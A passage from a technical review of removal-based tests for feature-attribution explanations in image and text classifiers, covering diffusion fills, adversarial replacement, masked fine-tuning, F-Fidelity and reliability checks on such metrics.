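Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, try to stop the generator from restoring the class. Their test, FUD, uses a diffusion model, as GOAR does. It starts with the kept pixels in place and noise everywhere else, and removes the noise in many small steps. Three terms set the direction of each step:

$$\nabla \log P(x) \;-\; \nabla \log P(y \mid x) \;+\; \nabla \log P(\tilde{x} \mid x, M)$$

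The first term makes the picture more realistic. The second changes it to reduce the tested classifier's confidence in its original answer, $y$. The third holds the pixels that the mask $M$ keeps in the masked image $\tilde{x}$ at their original values. In practice, the program copies these pixels back after every step. Zhu and colleagues use the second term only for the last 5% of the steps, because a classifier's gradient provides little useful information while the picture is still mostly noise.

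The least relevant pixels were removed first from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Realism was checked with a detector meant to distinguish altered photographs from untouched ones, where a score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance.

| Fill | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's images were the hardest to detect, although on the ResNet-50 ROAD's averages were almost as hard. FUD takes about four seconds per image at its usual setting, which is much slower than filling with zeros but far faster than retraining.

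Zhu and colleagues also report that the classifier's confidence falls more steadily under FUD. On a scale where 1 means confidence fell at every step, the score for Integrated Gradients on the ResNet-50 rose from 0.22 to 0.69. A steady fall is easier to read but weak evidence of accuracy, because a test whose score depended only on the number of pixels kept would give a perfectly steady fall for every ranking, including a random one. The eleven methods they compared did not include a random ranking.

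Four of the eleven methods were Zhu and colleagues' own earlier work. These ranked first, second, third and sixth on the insertion score, but tenth, ninth, seventh and sixth under FUD. The test may have other faults, but its designers did not build it to favour their own methods.

A larger worry is how closely FUD's pictures match the originals. Zhu and colleagues removed the half of the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest and filled the gaps. They count it as a sign of quality that the results scored 0.95 for structural similarity to the original photographs, on a standard scale where 1 means identical. But if an attribution wrongly put the horse's legs in the bottom half and the generator restored them, the classifier would stay confident and the test would not detect the mistake. Only the second term guards against this, but a region that moves the classifier away from "horse"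 may contain evidence against a horse, when the test needs one with no evidence either way. Zhu and colleagues recognise a form of this risk. One reason they give for testing only one removal order is that the term would amplify adversarial effects if only unimportant pixels remained.

### Making the replacement deliberately harmful

In *AIM* (May 2026), Hsieh, Fang and Wei proposed abandoning realistic fills. They argue that interpolation, which ROAD uses, can leave class information in the filled region. Their method first computes an adversarial copy of the input, in which small changes to every feature together make the classifier fail. The tester then removes a feature by replacing its value with the one from the adversarial copy. Hsieh and colleagues set the size of the changes so that replacing every feature lowers accuracy to about chance.

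They compared this method with zeros and with a version of ROAD's fill on photographs, sound recordings and electrical recordings of brain activity. As a check, they also ranked features at random, which should make the curves for the two removal orders coincide. The gap between the curves was close to zero throughout for their method. It was 0.088 for ROAD's fill on spectrograms (pictures of sound frequencies over time) and 0.126 for zeros on brain recordings divided into time windows.

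Hsieh and colleagues interpret a large gap as bias in the replacement, but the check has limited power. Reversing a random ranking gives another random ranking, so with enough random draws the gap should average out to zero for any replacement applied the same way in both orders, however badly it disturbs the classifier. Replacing features with zeros passed the check on photographs with a gap of −0.001, even though Jain and colleagues had found that blacked-out patches make a ResNet classify images as crossword puzzles.

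The second check measured agreement between the removal orders. Agreement was highest with the adversarial replacement in 30 of 48 settings, with ROAD's fill in 10 and with zeros in 8. On ImageNet, however, ROAD's fill gave the highest agreement for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, against 0.49 to 0.61 for the adversarial replacement. Hsieh and colleagues warn that interpolation may produce high agreement because predictive information remains in the filled region. The same caution applies to the 30 settings where their adversarial replacement came first.

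The choice of replacement sometimes reversed which attribution method scored best. On spectrograms, the signed gradient was best under ROAD's fill, with the largest gap between the two curves (0.657). Under the adversarial replacement its gap was 0.003, about the same as for a random ranking, while the absolute gradient scored 0.427. The way the adversarial replacement works probably explains part of this reversal. It shifts each feature in whichever direction increases the error, so changing a feature with a large negative gradient increases the error as much as changing one with a large positive gradient, but a signed ranking puts features with large negative gradients at the bottom. The test therefore measures where a classifier is easy to attack, which is related to, but not the same as, what the classifier relied on. The adversarial changes are also small, so in a photograph the original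 horse may still be plainly visible.

### Should a replacement fit the features that remain?

ROAD and the generators all choose a replacement that fits the rest of the input. For tables, researchers call this conditional replacement. The tester draws the missing value from rows that match the input in the remaining columns, whereas marginal replacement draws it from all rows.

The table with two identical columns shows the difference. Suppose that A and B are both 1 in half of the rows and both 0 in the other half, and that the model outputs A and ignores B. For a row where both are 1, the average output is:

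| Removed | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With conditional replacement, the value of column B implies that A was 1, so the tester puts back the value just removed and can't determine which column the model reads. Retraining failed on the same table in the same way, so choosing a realistic fill to keep the original model doesn't avoid the problem. This shared failure may also be one reason why ROAD gives similar rankings with and without retraining.

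Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for marginal replacement. They work with Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a feature's effect over the sets of other features that could be present. The output here is 0.5 above its average. Under conditional replacement, A and B each get 0.25 of credit although B has no influence on the output, whereas under marginal replacement A gets the full 0.5.

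Their reasoning comes from causal inference. Observing that A is 1 gives information about B, because the two are correlated in the data, but *setting* A to 1 does not. A person can enter any number as the model's first input and leave the second unchanged, however the two quantities are related in the world. An attribution describes how the inputs affect the output, so Janzing and colleagues hold that the tester should replace features in the same way. The widely used SHAP software had been justified by conditional replacement but used marginal replacement as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think marginal replacement was the correct choice, and they wrote the paper partly to stop others from trying to improve on it.

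A drawback of marginal replacement is that it creates rows that never occur, such as one where A is 0 and B is 1. Consider a second model, $g(a,b) = a + 5(a-b)^2$. In every real row the columns are equal, so the second term is zero and the model gives the same outputs as the first. Both models therefore fit the training data equally well. But for the row where both columns are 1, marginal replacement of B raises the average output from 1 to 3.5, while marginal replacement of A raises it to 3. Column B now looks more important than A because of the model's outputs on rows that never occur.

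*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that explanations should use only inputs that could plausibly occur, and offers two ways to compute them. One learns to fill in missing features realistically, and the other learns the resulting values directly. For $g$, conditional replacement of either column alone changes nothing, which fairly describes how the model behaves on real data. Janzing and colleagues could reply that $g$ does contain B, and that an engineer would want to know this before a faulty sensor makes the columns disagree. Which answer is better depends on whether the user cares about the formula or only about its behaviour on ordinary inputs. Marginal replacement seems better for testing whether an attribution describes what the model computes, provided that the model's output on unusual combinations is meaningful.

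*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticizes both marginal and conditional replacement. Suppose that a loan model reads only income, and that education raises income. Marginal replacement gives education no credit, because this method captures only direct effects on the output. Conditional replacement credits education for any correlation with income, whatever the cause. The paper proposes crediting education only for the part of income that it brings about, which requires knowing how the features influence each other. Applicants may want that explanation, but it is partly a claim about the world, which a removal test run on the model alone can't check.

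For photographs, marginal replacement would mean filling the removed patch with the patch at the same position in another photograph, which might put a square of sea in the middle of a horse. The result would be as unnatural as an image with a grey patch. A conditional fill avoids this mismatch, but a generator given the horse's legs and tail must either paint the body back, so the test can't show whether the network used it, or leave the body out and produce an unrealistic image.

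## The case for training the model once to cope with missing features

A developer who can't make inputs with missing features look like ordinary data can hide random features during training, so that the model learns from such inputs. Because the features are hidden at random, the pattern of missing features reveals nothing about the class and doesn't depend on any attribution. The developer also trains the model only once, however many attributions they test.

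### What an unfamiliar input measures

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, first concede a point to those who test the trained model as it stands. If the model's confidence drops when the tester replaces some features, the replacement clearly caused the drop. Whether the output would have changed less if the model had seen such inputs in training is a question about a different model. Hase and colleagues therefore think that the complaint about distribution shift needs a stronger argument.

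Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. On inputs unlike anything in training, however, the model's output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designer's settings, which people don't expect an attribution to describe. Hase and colleagues call explanations shaped by these factors socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

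Their example is a BERT model that rates single words as positive or negative, tested by replacing the word with a mask token. A word's importance is its score minus the score for the mask token, which never appeared in the rating task. Suppose two training runs both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.3 and the other 0.8. The importance of "great" is 0.65 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. The models differ only in their response to the mask token, which no user would enter.

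### Training on random gaps

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add a second copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps the original's label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Keeping the label works even when the word that decided it is missing. If "The film was … good" comes from a positive review 80% of the time, the model learns to predict a probability of about 0.8 that the review is positive, which is the right answer for anyone who can't see the missing word.

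To measure how well the models had adapted to gaps, they removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded accuracy. Without the extra training, accuracy depended heavily on the replacement. For BERT on film reviews, it was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. The extra training, tested with BERT on the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

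For one replacement, a realistic fill, Hase and colleagues had a language model guess the missing words and averaged the classifier's answers over ten guesses. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement, but the comparison was uneven, which weakens this evidence against realistic fills. For the other replacements, they took the majority answer over ten random masks per text. The realistic fill was too slow for that, so they used a single mask.

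The training also changed the scores of explanations. For one method, which tries up to 1,000 random sets of words and keeps the best, comprehensiveness on the question-answering dataset BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points, and sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues think high scores are easier to find on unfamiliar inputs because more sets of words push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring ordinary models for being "more easily explained".

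Some rankings also changed. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for words that almost always fix the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 against 20.0) but worse after the extra training (31.0 against 27.1). Sufficiency improved for Integrated Gradients on all five main datasets. These results compare different models, each with newly computed attributions, so the changes could come from either the attributions or the test.

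The evidence about random starting weights is less direct. Hase and colleagues give confidence intervals that cover variation between training runs and between texts. If the extra training reduced the influence of chance, the intervals should narrow. For comprehensiveness, they narrowed in 39 of 40 comparisons, but the scores were also mostly smaller. For sufficiency, they narrowed in only 23 of 40.

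### A separate model for evaluation

The network trained on randomly hidden pixels that exposed L2X's one-pixel code is called EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues train it by flipping a fair coin for every feature of every example and hiding the feature on tails. The network $q$ learns to predict the label $y$ from what remains by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{B}(0.5)}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\right]$$

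where $r$ is the record of coin flips and $m(x,r)$ is the masked input. If training succeeds completely, $q$ gives the correct probability of each label for any set of visible features.

EVAL-X can also expose an explainer that leaves out a feature the answer depends on. In one artificial dataset, the eleventh feature determines which of two formulas produces the label. INVASE, an explainer trained together with its own prediction network, can omit this feature and select only those in the correct formula, because its network can infer the formula from which features were selected. INVASE selected the eleventh feature only 41% of the time. Its selections scored 0.803 with its own network and 0.740 with EVAL-X, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. REAL-X, an alternative explainer by Jethani and colleagues, trains its prediction network on random masks. It always selected the eleventh feature,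 and its selections scored 0.782 with its own network and 0.774 with EVAL-X.

Hiding features by coin flip covers some amounts of missing data much better than others. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, it nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. EVAL-X's training therefore included practically no images with one visible pixel, the kind used to evaluate L2X. Its accuracy on those images was 11.4%, about what a network would get by always answering "1". The conclusion about L2X is surely right, but the training masks should cover the amounts of missing data used in the test.

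Hase and colleagues object that a separate evaluator may not reflect the model that people use. In the table with two identical columns, A and B, EVAL-X can predict the label from either column, even if the original model uses only A. Training EVAL-X to predict the original model's outputs instead of the labels would not help, because those outputs can also be predicted from B.

### Masked fine-tuning for language models

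Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the need for a separate evaluator by training the model people will use to handle any number of masked tokens. They start from RoBERTa, which has already learned to predict masked words. But such models are usually trained with only about 12% to 15% of tokens masked, while a removal test masks up to 100%. Further training on complete texts can also make them forget what the mask token means.

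Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half the texts in each training batch intact. For each of the other texts, it picks a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and masks tokens at random at that rate. They found no loss of performance on complete texts across 16 datasets. When they applied this masking to every text in the batch, performance fell and training often became unstable.

Models trained this way needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial question-answering tasks the larger RoBERTa failed to train properly in up to three of five runs. Madsen and colleagues suspect that better settings would fix these failures.

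One simple check is to mask the whole text, which leaves only its length visible. A model that handles masks properly should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning matched it.

Nobody knows what accuracy to expect on partly masked texts, so Madsen and colleagues examine the network's internal units. They run the network on randomly masked validation texts and record the units' values. They then mask a new text in the order an attribution gives and calculate how unusual each unit's value is compared with that record. They combine these results into one p-value, correcting for the number of comparisons, and treat the masked texts as unfamiliar if the p-value is below 5%.

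This check is important because the words removed according to an attribution aren't random. Text missing every adjective may still be out of distribution for a model trained on text with random gaps. Hase and colleagues tried training on masks from real explanations, but only to a limited extent. Doing so fully would have required up to a thousand times as many runs of the model, the explanations kept changing as the model learned, and the resulting scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models.

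The texts that Madsen and colleagues masked by attribution generally passed the check after masked fine-tuning but often failed it after ordinary fine-tuning. Passing doesn't prove that the texts are familiar, since this kind of statistical test can only find evidence that they aren't. The check can also raise false alarms. In a few datasets, it flagged fully masked texts even though the models were as accurate on them as expected. This probably happened because the record contained few such texts.

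Once the model has been trained to cope with missing features, the removal test follows the same steps as Recursive ROAR, including a new attribution after each round of masking, but without retraining. On film reviews, the relative area between the random curve and the attribution's curve was 40.4% for gradients, compared with 26.1% under Recursive ROAR, and 45.3% for Integrated Gradients with the signs ignored, compared with 32.9%. The two tests used different models, and Recursive ROAR leaks the label, so the increase may come from the model, the test or both.

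The highest score was 187.3%, for a method that searches directly for the masking order with the best result. Scores can exceed 100% because a ranking that uses signs can remove all the evidence for the right answer and leave the evidence against it, which pushes accuracy below that for fully masked text. Leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and measures the change in output, also did well, scoring 54.9% on film reviews with signs ignored. Madsen and colleagues expected methods based on masking to benefit from a model trained to handle masks, but these methods also benefit from a test that masks words.

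### F-Fidelity, step by step

It is difficult to train an image classifier to cope with every possible set of missing features. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) train the classifier with only a small share of features missing, and never remove a larger share in the test.

1. Copy the classifier and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fraction $\beta$ of the input. The default is 10%.
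2. Compute an attribution for each test input and mark the $s$ highest-scored features as the explanation.
3. Remove a random half of those features, or fewer if half would exceed the limit from step 1. Run the copy and record whether its answer is right.
4. Repeat step 3 with 50 random selections and average the results. The score is the resulting fall in accuracy, which should be large.
5. Do the same with the features outside the explanation. This fall should be small.

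If an input has $n$ features, the share of the explanation that the tester removes is

$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.5. For an image of 1,000 pixels, the limit is 100. An explanation of 50 pixels loses 25 of them, and one of 400 pixels loses 100 instead of 200.

Fine-tuning makes an image network much better at tolerating missing pixels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, zeroing a random 10% of the pixels reduced a ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%. The fine-tuned copy was 73.0% accurate on images altered in the same way.

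Most of the computing time goes to a single round of fine-tuning. Comparing two attribution methods on a 200-class dataset took 4,026 seconds this way and 7,378 seconds with ROAR. Each further method would add about 550 seconds, compared with about 3,700 for ROAR.

Testers can also use the scores to estimate how many features matter. Suppose that 100 pixels matter equally, the rest don't matter at all, and the attribution ranks them correctly. If the tester removes 50 pixels at random from the top 100, all 50 matter, compared with only about 25 if the tester draws them from the top 200. The fall in accuracy is therefore largest when the explanation has the right size. Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised assumptions. On coloured handwritten digits, the curves changed direction roughly where expected, though the transitions were smooth.

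### Attributions spoiled with noise

Zheng and colleagues checked their test on attributions with a known order of quality. They made six versions of one attribution, with noise levels from 0% to 100% in steps of 20%. More noise should make an attribution worse, so removing the features it rates most relevant should reduce accuracy less. The ideal rank correlation between noise level and fall in accuracy is therefore −1 when the most relevant features are removed and +1 when the least relevant are.

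The table gives the correlations for most relevant first on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet, combining explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the image.

| Test | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad-Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.68 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | −0.66 |
| Random subsets, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM, plain removal and ROAR ranked the versions in nearly the reverse of the correct order. F-Fidelity was the only test with a clearly negative correlation, −0.60, but it still ranked some of the six versions out of order. For LayerCAM, a related attribution method, F-Fidelity's correlation was only −0.26.

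The third row separates the effect of removing random subsets from the effect of fine-tuning. Removing random subsets gave a perfect result without fine-tuning for SmoothGrad-Squared and for Grad-CAM on the 200-class dataset. The improvement came from fine-tuning for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 and for a set of readings from industrial boilers.

All four tests scored 1.00 for both attributions when they removed the least relevant features first. A tester who used that order on these images would not have needed F-Fidelity.

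On text, plain removal was already close to perfect at ranking an attribution against noisier copies of itself, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it for models that cope well with missing features. This ranking is fairly easy, and a test can get it right even when its scores are far off, so the result can be consistent with the large effects that Hase and colleagues found on text. In the F-Fidelity experiments, masking only a tenth of the tokens lowered the accuracy of one text network, a small transformer, by 7.6 points.

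Adding noise to a faithful attribution should make it worse on average, which gives a true ranking. But if the original is no better than chance, noise doesn't make it worse, and the supposedly correct order is arbitrary. The experiment therefore assumes that Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-Squared contain real information about these networks, which is probably true.

Noise also changes the mask's shape by breaking a solid Grad-CAM patch into scattered pixels. Scattered holes disrupt a network more when it hasn't been trained to handle missing features, which probably explains why plain removal ranked the noisier versions higher. ROAR normally favours solid patches, so its score of 0.99 needs another explanation. Mask leakage is a likely one, because the shape of a clean Grad-CAM patch can reveal the class to a retrained network, and noise removes that information. F-Fidelity removes random pixels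 from within the marked region, so its holes are less solid whatever the attribution. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that F-Fidelity would correctly rank two methods whose maps have different shapes.

### Deleting one patch at a time

In F-Fidelity, the gaps in the test are the same size as those in training but may be in different positions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, get an exact match by using a very simple test. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch deleted from half of the training images. The test then deletes each patch in turn, so it uses the same 16 masks as training, where all were equally common.

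Their score is the rank correlation between each patch's total attribution and the fall in the raw class score when that patch is missing. For example, four patches with attributions of 5, 3, 1 and −2 might cause falls of 4, 2, 3 and −1. The second and third patches are in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8 rather than 1. Because the score uses only ranks, a network can't raise it just by giving more extreme outputs, so the score is also suitable for comparing different networks.

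Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 to handle missing patches barely changed its accuracy on complete images, which went from 76.1% to 76.9%. On images missing the patches whose deletion does the most damage, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning therefore removed about a third of the original 34-point loss.

Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods and found that signed scores often did better than absolute ones, which contradicts some earlier work. The result makes sense for their test, because deleting a patch that counts against a class raises that class's score, and only a signed attribution can predict that.

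The drawback of the exact match is that the test never removes two patches together, so it can't detect when a network needs at least one of two redundant patches. Infidelity allows larger alterations, and in Shanklin and colleagues' description the tester must specify how the random alterations are drawn. A developer could train on the same alterations, but would lose the simplicity of having only 16.

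### Whether it is still the same model

The main objection to F-Fidelity, which critics also made to ROAR, is that it uses a fine-tuned copy of the classifier to score explanations of the original. Zheng and colleagues answer that the copy behaves much like the original. Its accuracy on complete CIFAR-100 images differed by only 0.13 points, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted similar regions.

Neither observation is conclusive, because two networks can be equally accurate while using different evidence, and similar-looking heatmaps are weak evidence, for the same reasons that led researchers to removal tests. Some copies also differed from their originals in accuracy. The copy of a vision transformer was 3.3 points less accurate on complete images, and the copy of a network for the boiler data was 4.2 points more accurate. Zheng and colleagues also found that allowing larger gaps in training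 made the copy more robust but lowered its agreement with the original's predictions, which is one reason to keep the limit near 10%.

A better reply, from Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues, is to deploy the model that was trained with missing features. The attribution, the test and the predictions users receive then all involve the same weights. On text, the loss of accuracy seems small enough for this to be practical. But a developer has to choose this approach before training the final model, which Madsen and colleagues acknowledge is a significant limitation.

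Even if the deployed model is the one trained with random gaps, that training can hide which feature it uses when nothing is missing. A model trained this way on the two-column table may read only A when both columns are present, but it learns to switch to B whenever A is missing. Removing A then leaves accuracy at 100%, so the test does not reward an attribution that correctly credits A. The accuracy of an ordinary model that read only A would have fallen to 50%. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor might welcome the model trained with gaps because it can do without A, but someone asking why it made a particular prediction would still not know which column it read.

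### Use with large language models

Most of this work uses classifiers. Retraining a very large language model to test explanations would be expensive, so researchers tend to alter the finished model's input or attention instead. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the highest- or lowest-scored context tokens, in steps up to 20%, while the model generates its answer. This limit, like F-Fidelity's, keeps the gaps small, but even small gaps are new to the model unless its training included them.

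Madsen and colleagues suggest adding a mask token to such models by hiding random input tokens during training while the model still learns to predict the next token. They note that Vafa and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2021. For classification, a developer could also convert the model into one that fills in masked words.

The easiest suggestion to carry out requires no training. The tester replaces words with "[REDACTED]" and tells the model in the prompt that some content may be missing. A model that follows instructions well may treat the marker as missing content, since its training data probably includes redacted documents. But redaction can also convey information. In a letter about a court case, a blacked-out name suggests that someone wanted to keep it secret, which could change the model's answer.

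## How often the tests agree, and how they are themselves checked

Researchers need removal tests because nobody knows the correct attributions, which also means the tests can't be checked against them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) therefore borrows a distinction from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Researchers can check reliability without knowing the correct attributions, and an inconsistent test can't be valid, so most checks on removal tests look for inconsistency. These checks are therefore much better at exposing a bad test than at confirming a good one.

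### Whether different images give the same ranking

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored the pixels of each test image in five ways: plain gradients, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), and an edge detector as a control. They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each image, replacing them with either the dataset mean or random colours. They then ranked the five methods separately for each of the 10,000 test images.

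To measure how well these rankings agreed, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic designed for comparing human raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are random. If the disagreement between the images' rankings is 60% of what would be expected by chance, alpha is 0.4.

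Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, when they removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the mean. It fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, and to 0.13 when they also used random colours instead of the mean. So even when one method is clearly best on average over 10,000 images, that average can be a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image, which matters to a doctor looking at a single scan.

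Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed, because one method may be more faithful on frogs and another on ships. A test can also have high agreement without being valid. For example, a test that measured only the smoothness of a heatmap would rank Grad-CAM first on nearly every image and get an alpha close to 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses these checks, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to make the rankings more consistent by changing how the model is trained. This may help with comparing attribution methods in general, but not with testing an explanation of an existing model.

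### Whether the two removal orders agree

In the same experiment, changing the removal order nearly reversed the result. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input did best with mean replacement and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When they removed the least relevant first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best with both replacements, and gradient times input came last. The edge detector had no access to the network, so its success suggests that a method can do well on this test without reflecting how the network works. It gives low scores to flat areas such as plain sky, and replacing those with the mean removes little that the network uses.

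Signed scores caused another problem. DeepSHAP and gradient times input did worse than a random ranking when the least relevant pixels were removed first, because that order starts with the pixels that count most strongly against the class. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images and could hardly rise. Both methods beat the random ranking on the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.8 or lower.

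Tomsett and colleagues also compared the two orders image by image. For DeepSHAP, the falls in the network's score under the two orders had a correlation of 0.77. A large fall is good in one order and bad in the other, so DeepSHAP tended to look worst in one order on the images where it looked best in the other. This is probably because some images lose their label easily however the attribution ranks their pixels.

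Subtracting one curve from the other removes some of this effect. Suppose that losing half of the evidence would leave a score of 0.3 with the most relevant patches removed and 0.8 with the least relevant removed. If the replacement itself disrupts the network and lowers both scores by another 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.6, but the difference is still 0.5. A 2024 paper by Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, is about this separation of the replacement from the ranking. Subtraction works only if the disruption is equal in both orders, and it won't be if one order removes a solid region and the other removes scattered patches.

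Rong and colleagues supported ROAD by showing that it ranks attribution methods similarly whether the most or the least important features are removed first. Such agreement is also limited evidence for a test, because both orders replace the removed features in the same way.

### Slight and severe disturbances

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) compared three attribution methods on a network that classifies digits pasted onto photographs. They used two tests of faithfulness, pixel flipping and a correlation between attribution scores and changes in output. Plain gradients ranked first in one test and last in the other.

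They argue that nobody can verify a score computed from an unverifiable attribution. But a tester can control the image and the network's weights, and can see whether the prediction changes. Their framework, MetaQuantus, uses this to look for two kinds of failure: scores that move noticeably when the image or weights are altered too slightly to change the prediction, and scores that don't change clearly when the alteration is severe enough to disrupt it. Klotz and colleagues measured the reliability of their satellite-image tests in the same way.

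MetaQuantus can expose a test that gives similar scores to a trained network and a scrambled one, which is a serious fault. It can't establish that a test measures faithfulness, and Hedström and colleagues don't claim that it does. For example, a test that multiplies the network's confidence by the smoothness of the heatmap would probably give steady scores under slight noise and different scores under severe noise, even though it doesn't measure which features the network used. Zheng and colleagues' check is more demanding because it fixes the correct order of increasingly noisy copies of an attribution beforehand, but it only orders versions of the same map.

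### What a random ranking reveals

A score is easy to misread without a control to compare it with, as a study of factory inspection shows. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They used Grad-CAM to explain the convolutional networks and attention rollout to explain a small vision transformer. Attention rollout multiplies attention weights across the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the answer. The table gives deletion scores for 198 wafer maps, where lower is better.

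| Network and attribution | Zeros | Random ranking, zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 |
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| Vision transformer, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 |

Compared with the random ranking's 0.508, DenseNet's 0.544 is no evidence that the heatmap found anything the network relied on, though the score alone would look merely mediocre. The difference is small compared with the variation between wafers, so it doesn't establish that Grad-CAM was worse than chance, and Jia and colleagues say only that it was no better. Attention rollout beat its random control by 0.259. The controls also make the comparison between networks fairer, because random removal affected all three about equally.

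The heatmaps support the verdict on Grad-CAM. For the ResNet, nearly the same blob appeared in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Such a map would score well on a stability check, because a heatmap that doesn't depend on the input doesn't change with it. DenseNet's maps in fact changed the least on a typical wafer when Jia and colleagues rotated or shifted it slightly.

Repeating the experiment from new random starting points also can't show whether the ranking depends on a setting that stays fixed, such as the replacement value. Jia and colleagues trained each network from three random starting points and got the same ranking every time, with average scores that barely changed. Yet switching from zeros to blur moved attention rollout from first place to last among the three pairs in the table.

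Zero is the background value on a wafer map, so it probably removes a small defect more completely than blur does, which is a good reason to prefer it here. However, the comparison of the two replacements includes no random score for blur, so 0.693 could be a failure or a modest success.

The result also didn't hold on another dataset, which contained photographs of manufactured objects. There, ResNet with Grad-CAM had the best deletion score (0.413) and attention rollout had the worst (0.770). Attention rollout still overlapped most with the defects that people had marked, so a map can highlight a defect without ranking highest the pixels the network depends on.

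### When the model hardly reacts

A test also needs a model whose output can change when features are removed. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether a photograph in a product review is real or AI-generated. They wanted heatmaps that could justify rejecting a photograph, and required that removing the highlighted region change the classifier's score more than removing a region chosen by a random map.

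With the first classifier, no map met this standard on photographs that an AI tool had partly edited. But the classifier had classified 96 of the 100 edited photographs as real. Its output was strongly negative no matter what the tester removed, so the test had almost nothing to measure.

A second run of the test used a better classifier and seventeen maps, two of which were controls that ignore the classifier. Twelve maps beat the random map on 200 edited photographs, and eight beat it on 60 fully generated ones. Neither control beat it on either set. The uncertainty narrowed by far more than the roughly 30% expected from doubling the number of edited photographs alone.

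An appendix to the paper limits the negative result to this task, on the grounds that signs of AI generation are spread across a picture rather than concentrated in one object. That may make attribution harder, but the second classifier did the same task. The main text's explanation, that the result depended on the classifier, is better. Even the better classifier called 125 of the 200 edited photographs real.

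The full set of 368 edited photographs used by Kuturin and colleagues came from only 217 scenes. Because two edits of one scene aren't independent evidence, they treated the scene as the unit, which widened their confidence intervals by 5% to 64%. They also report how many maps each score is based on. RISE appeared to locate the edits well, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive scores, so its result was based on those five. Another method returned only zeros for every photograph because of how the software computed attention.

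All the main results used blur as the replacement, which may favour methods that work by blurring regions. When Kuturin and colleagues also tried the mean colour with the first classifier, the average advantage of their region-based maps changed from negative to positive. Every interval included zero, and a few photographs dominated the averages. One map had an average advantage of 2.359 over the random map but beat it on only 53 of 120 photographs.

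### Models with a known answer

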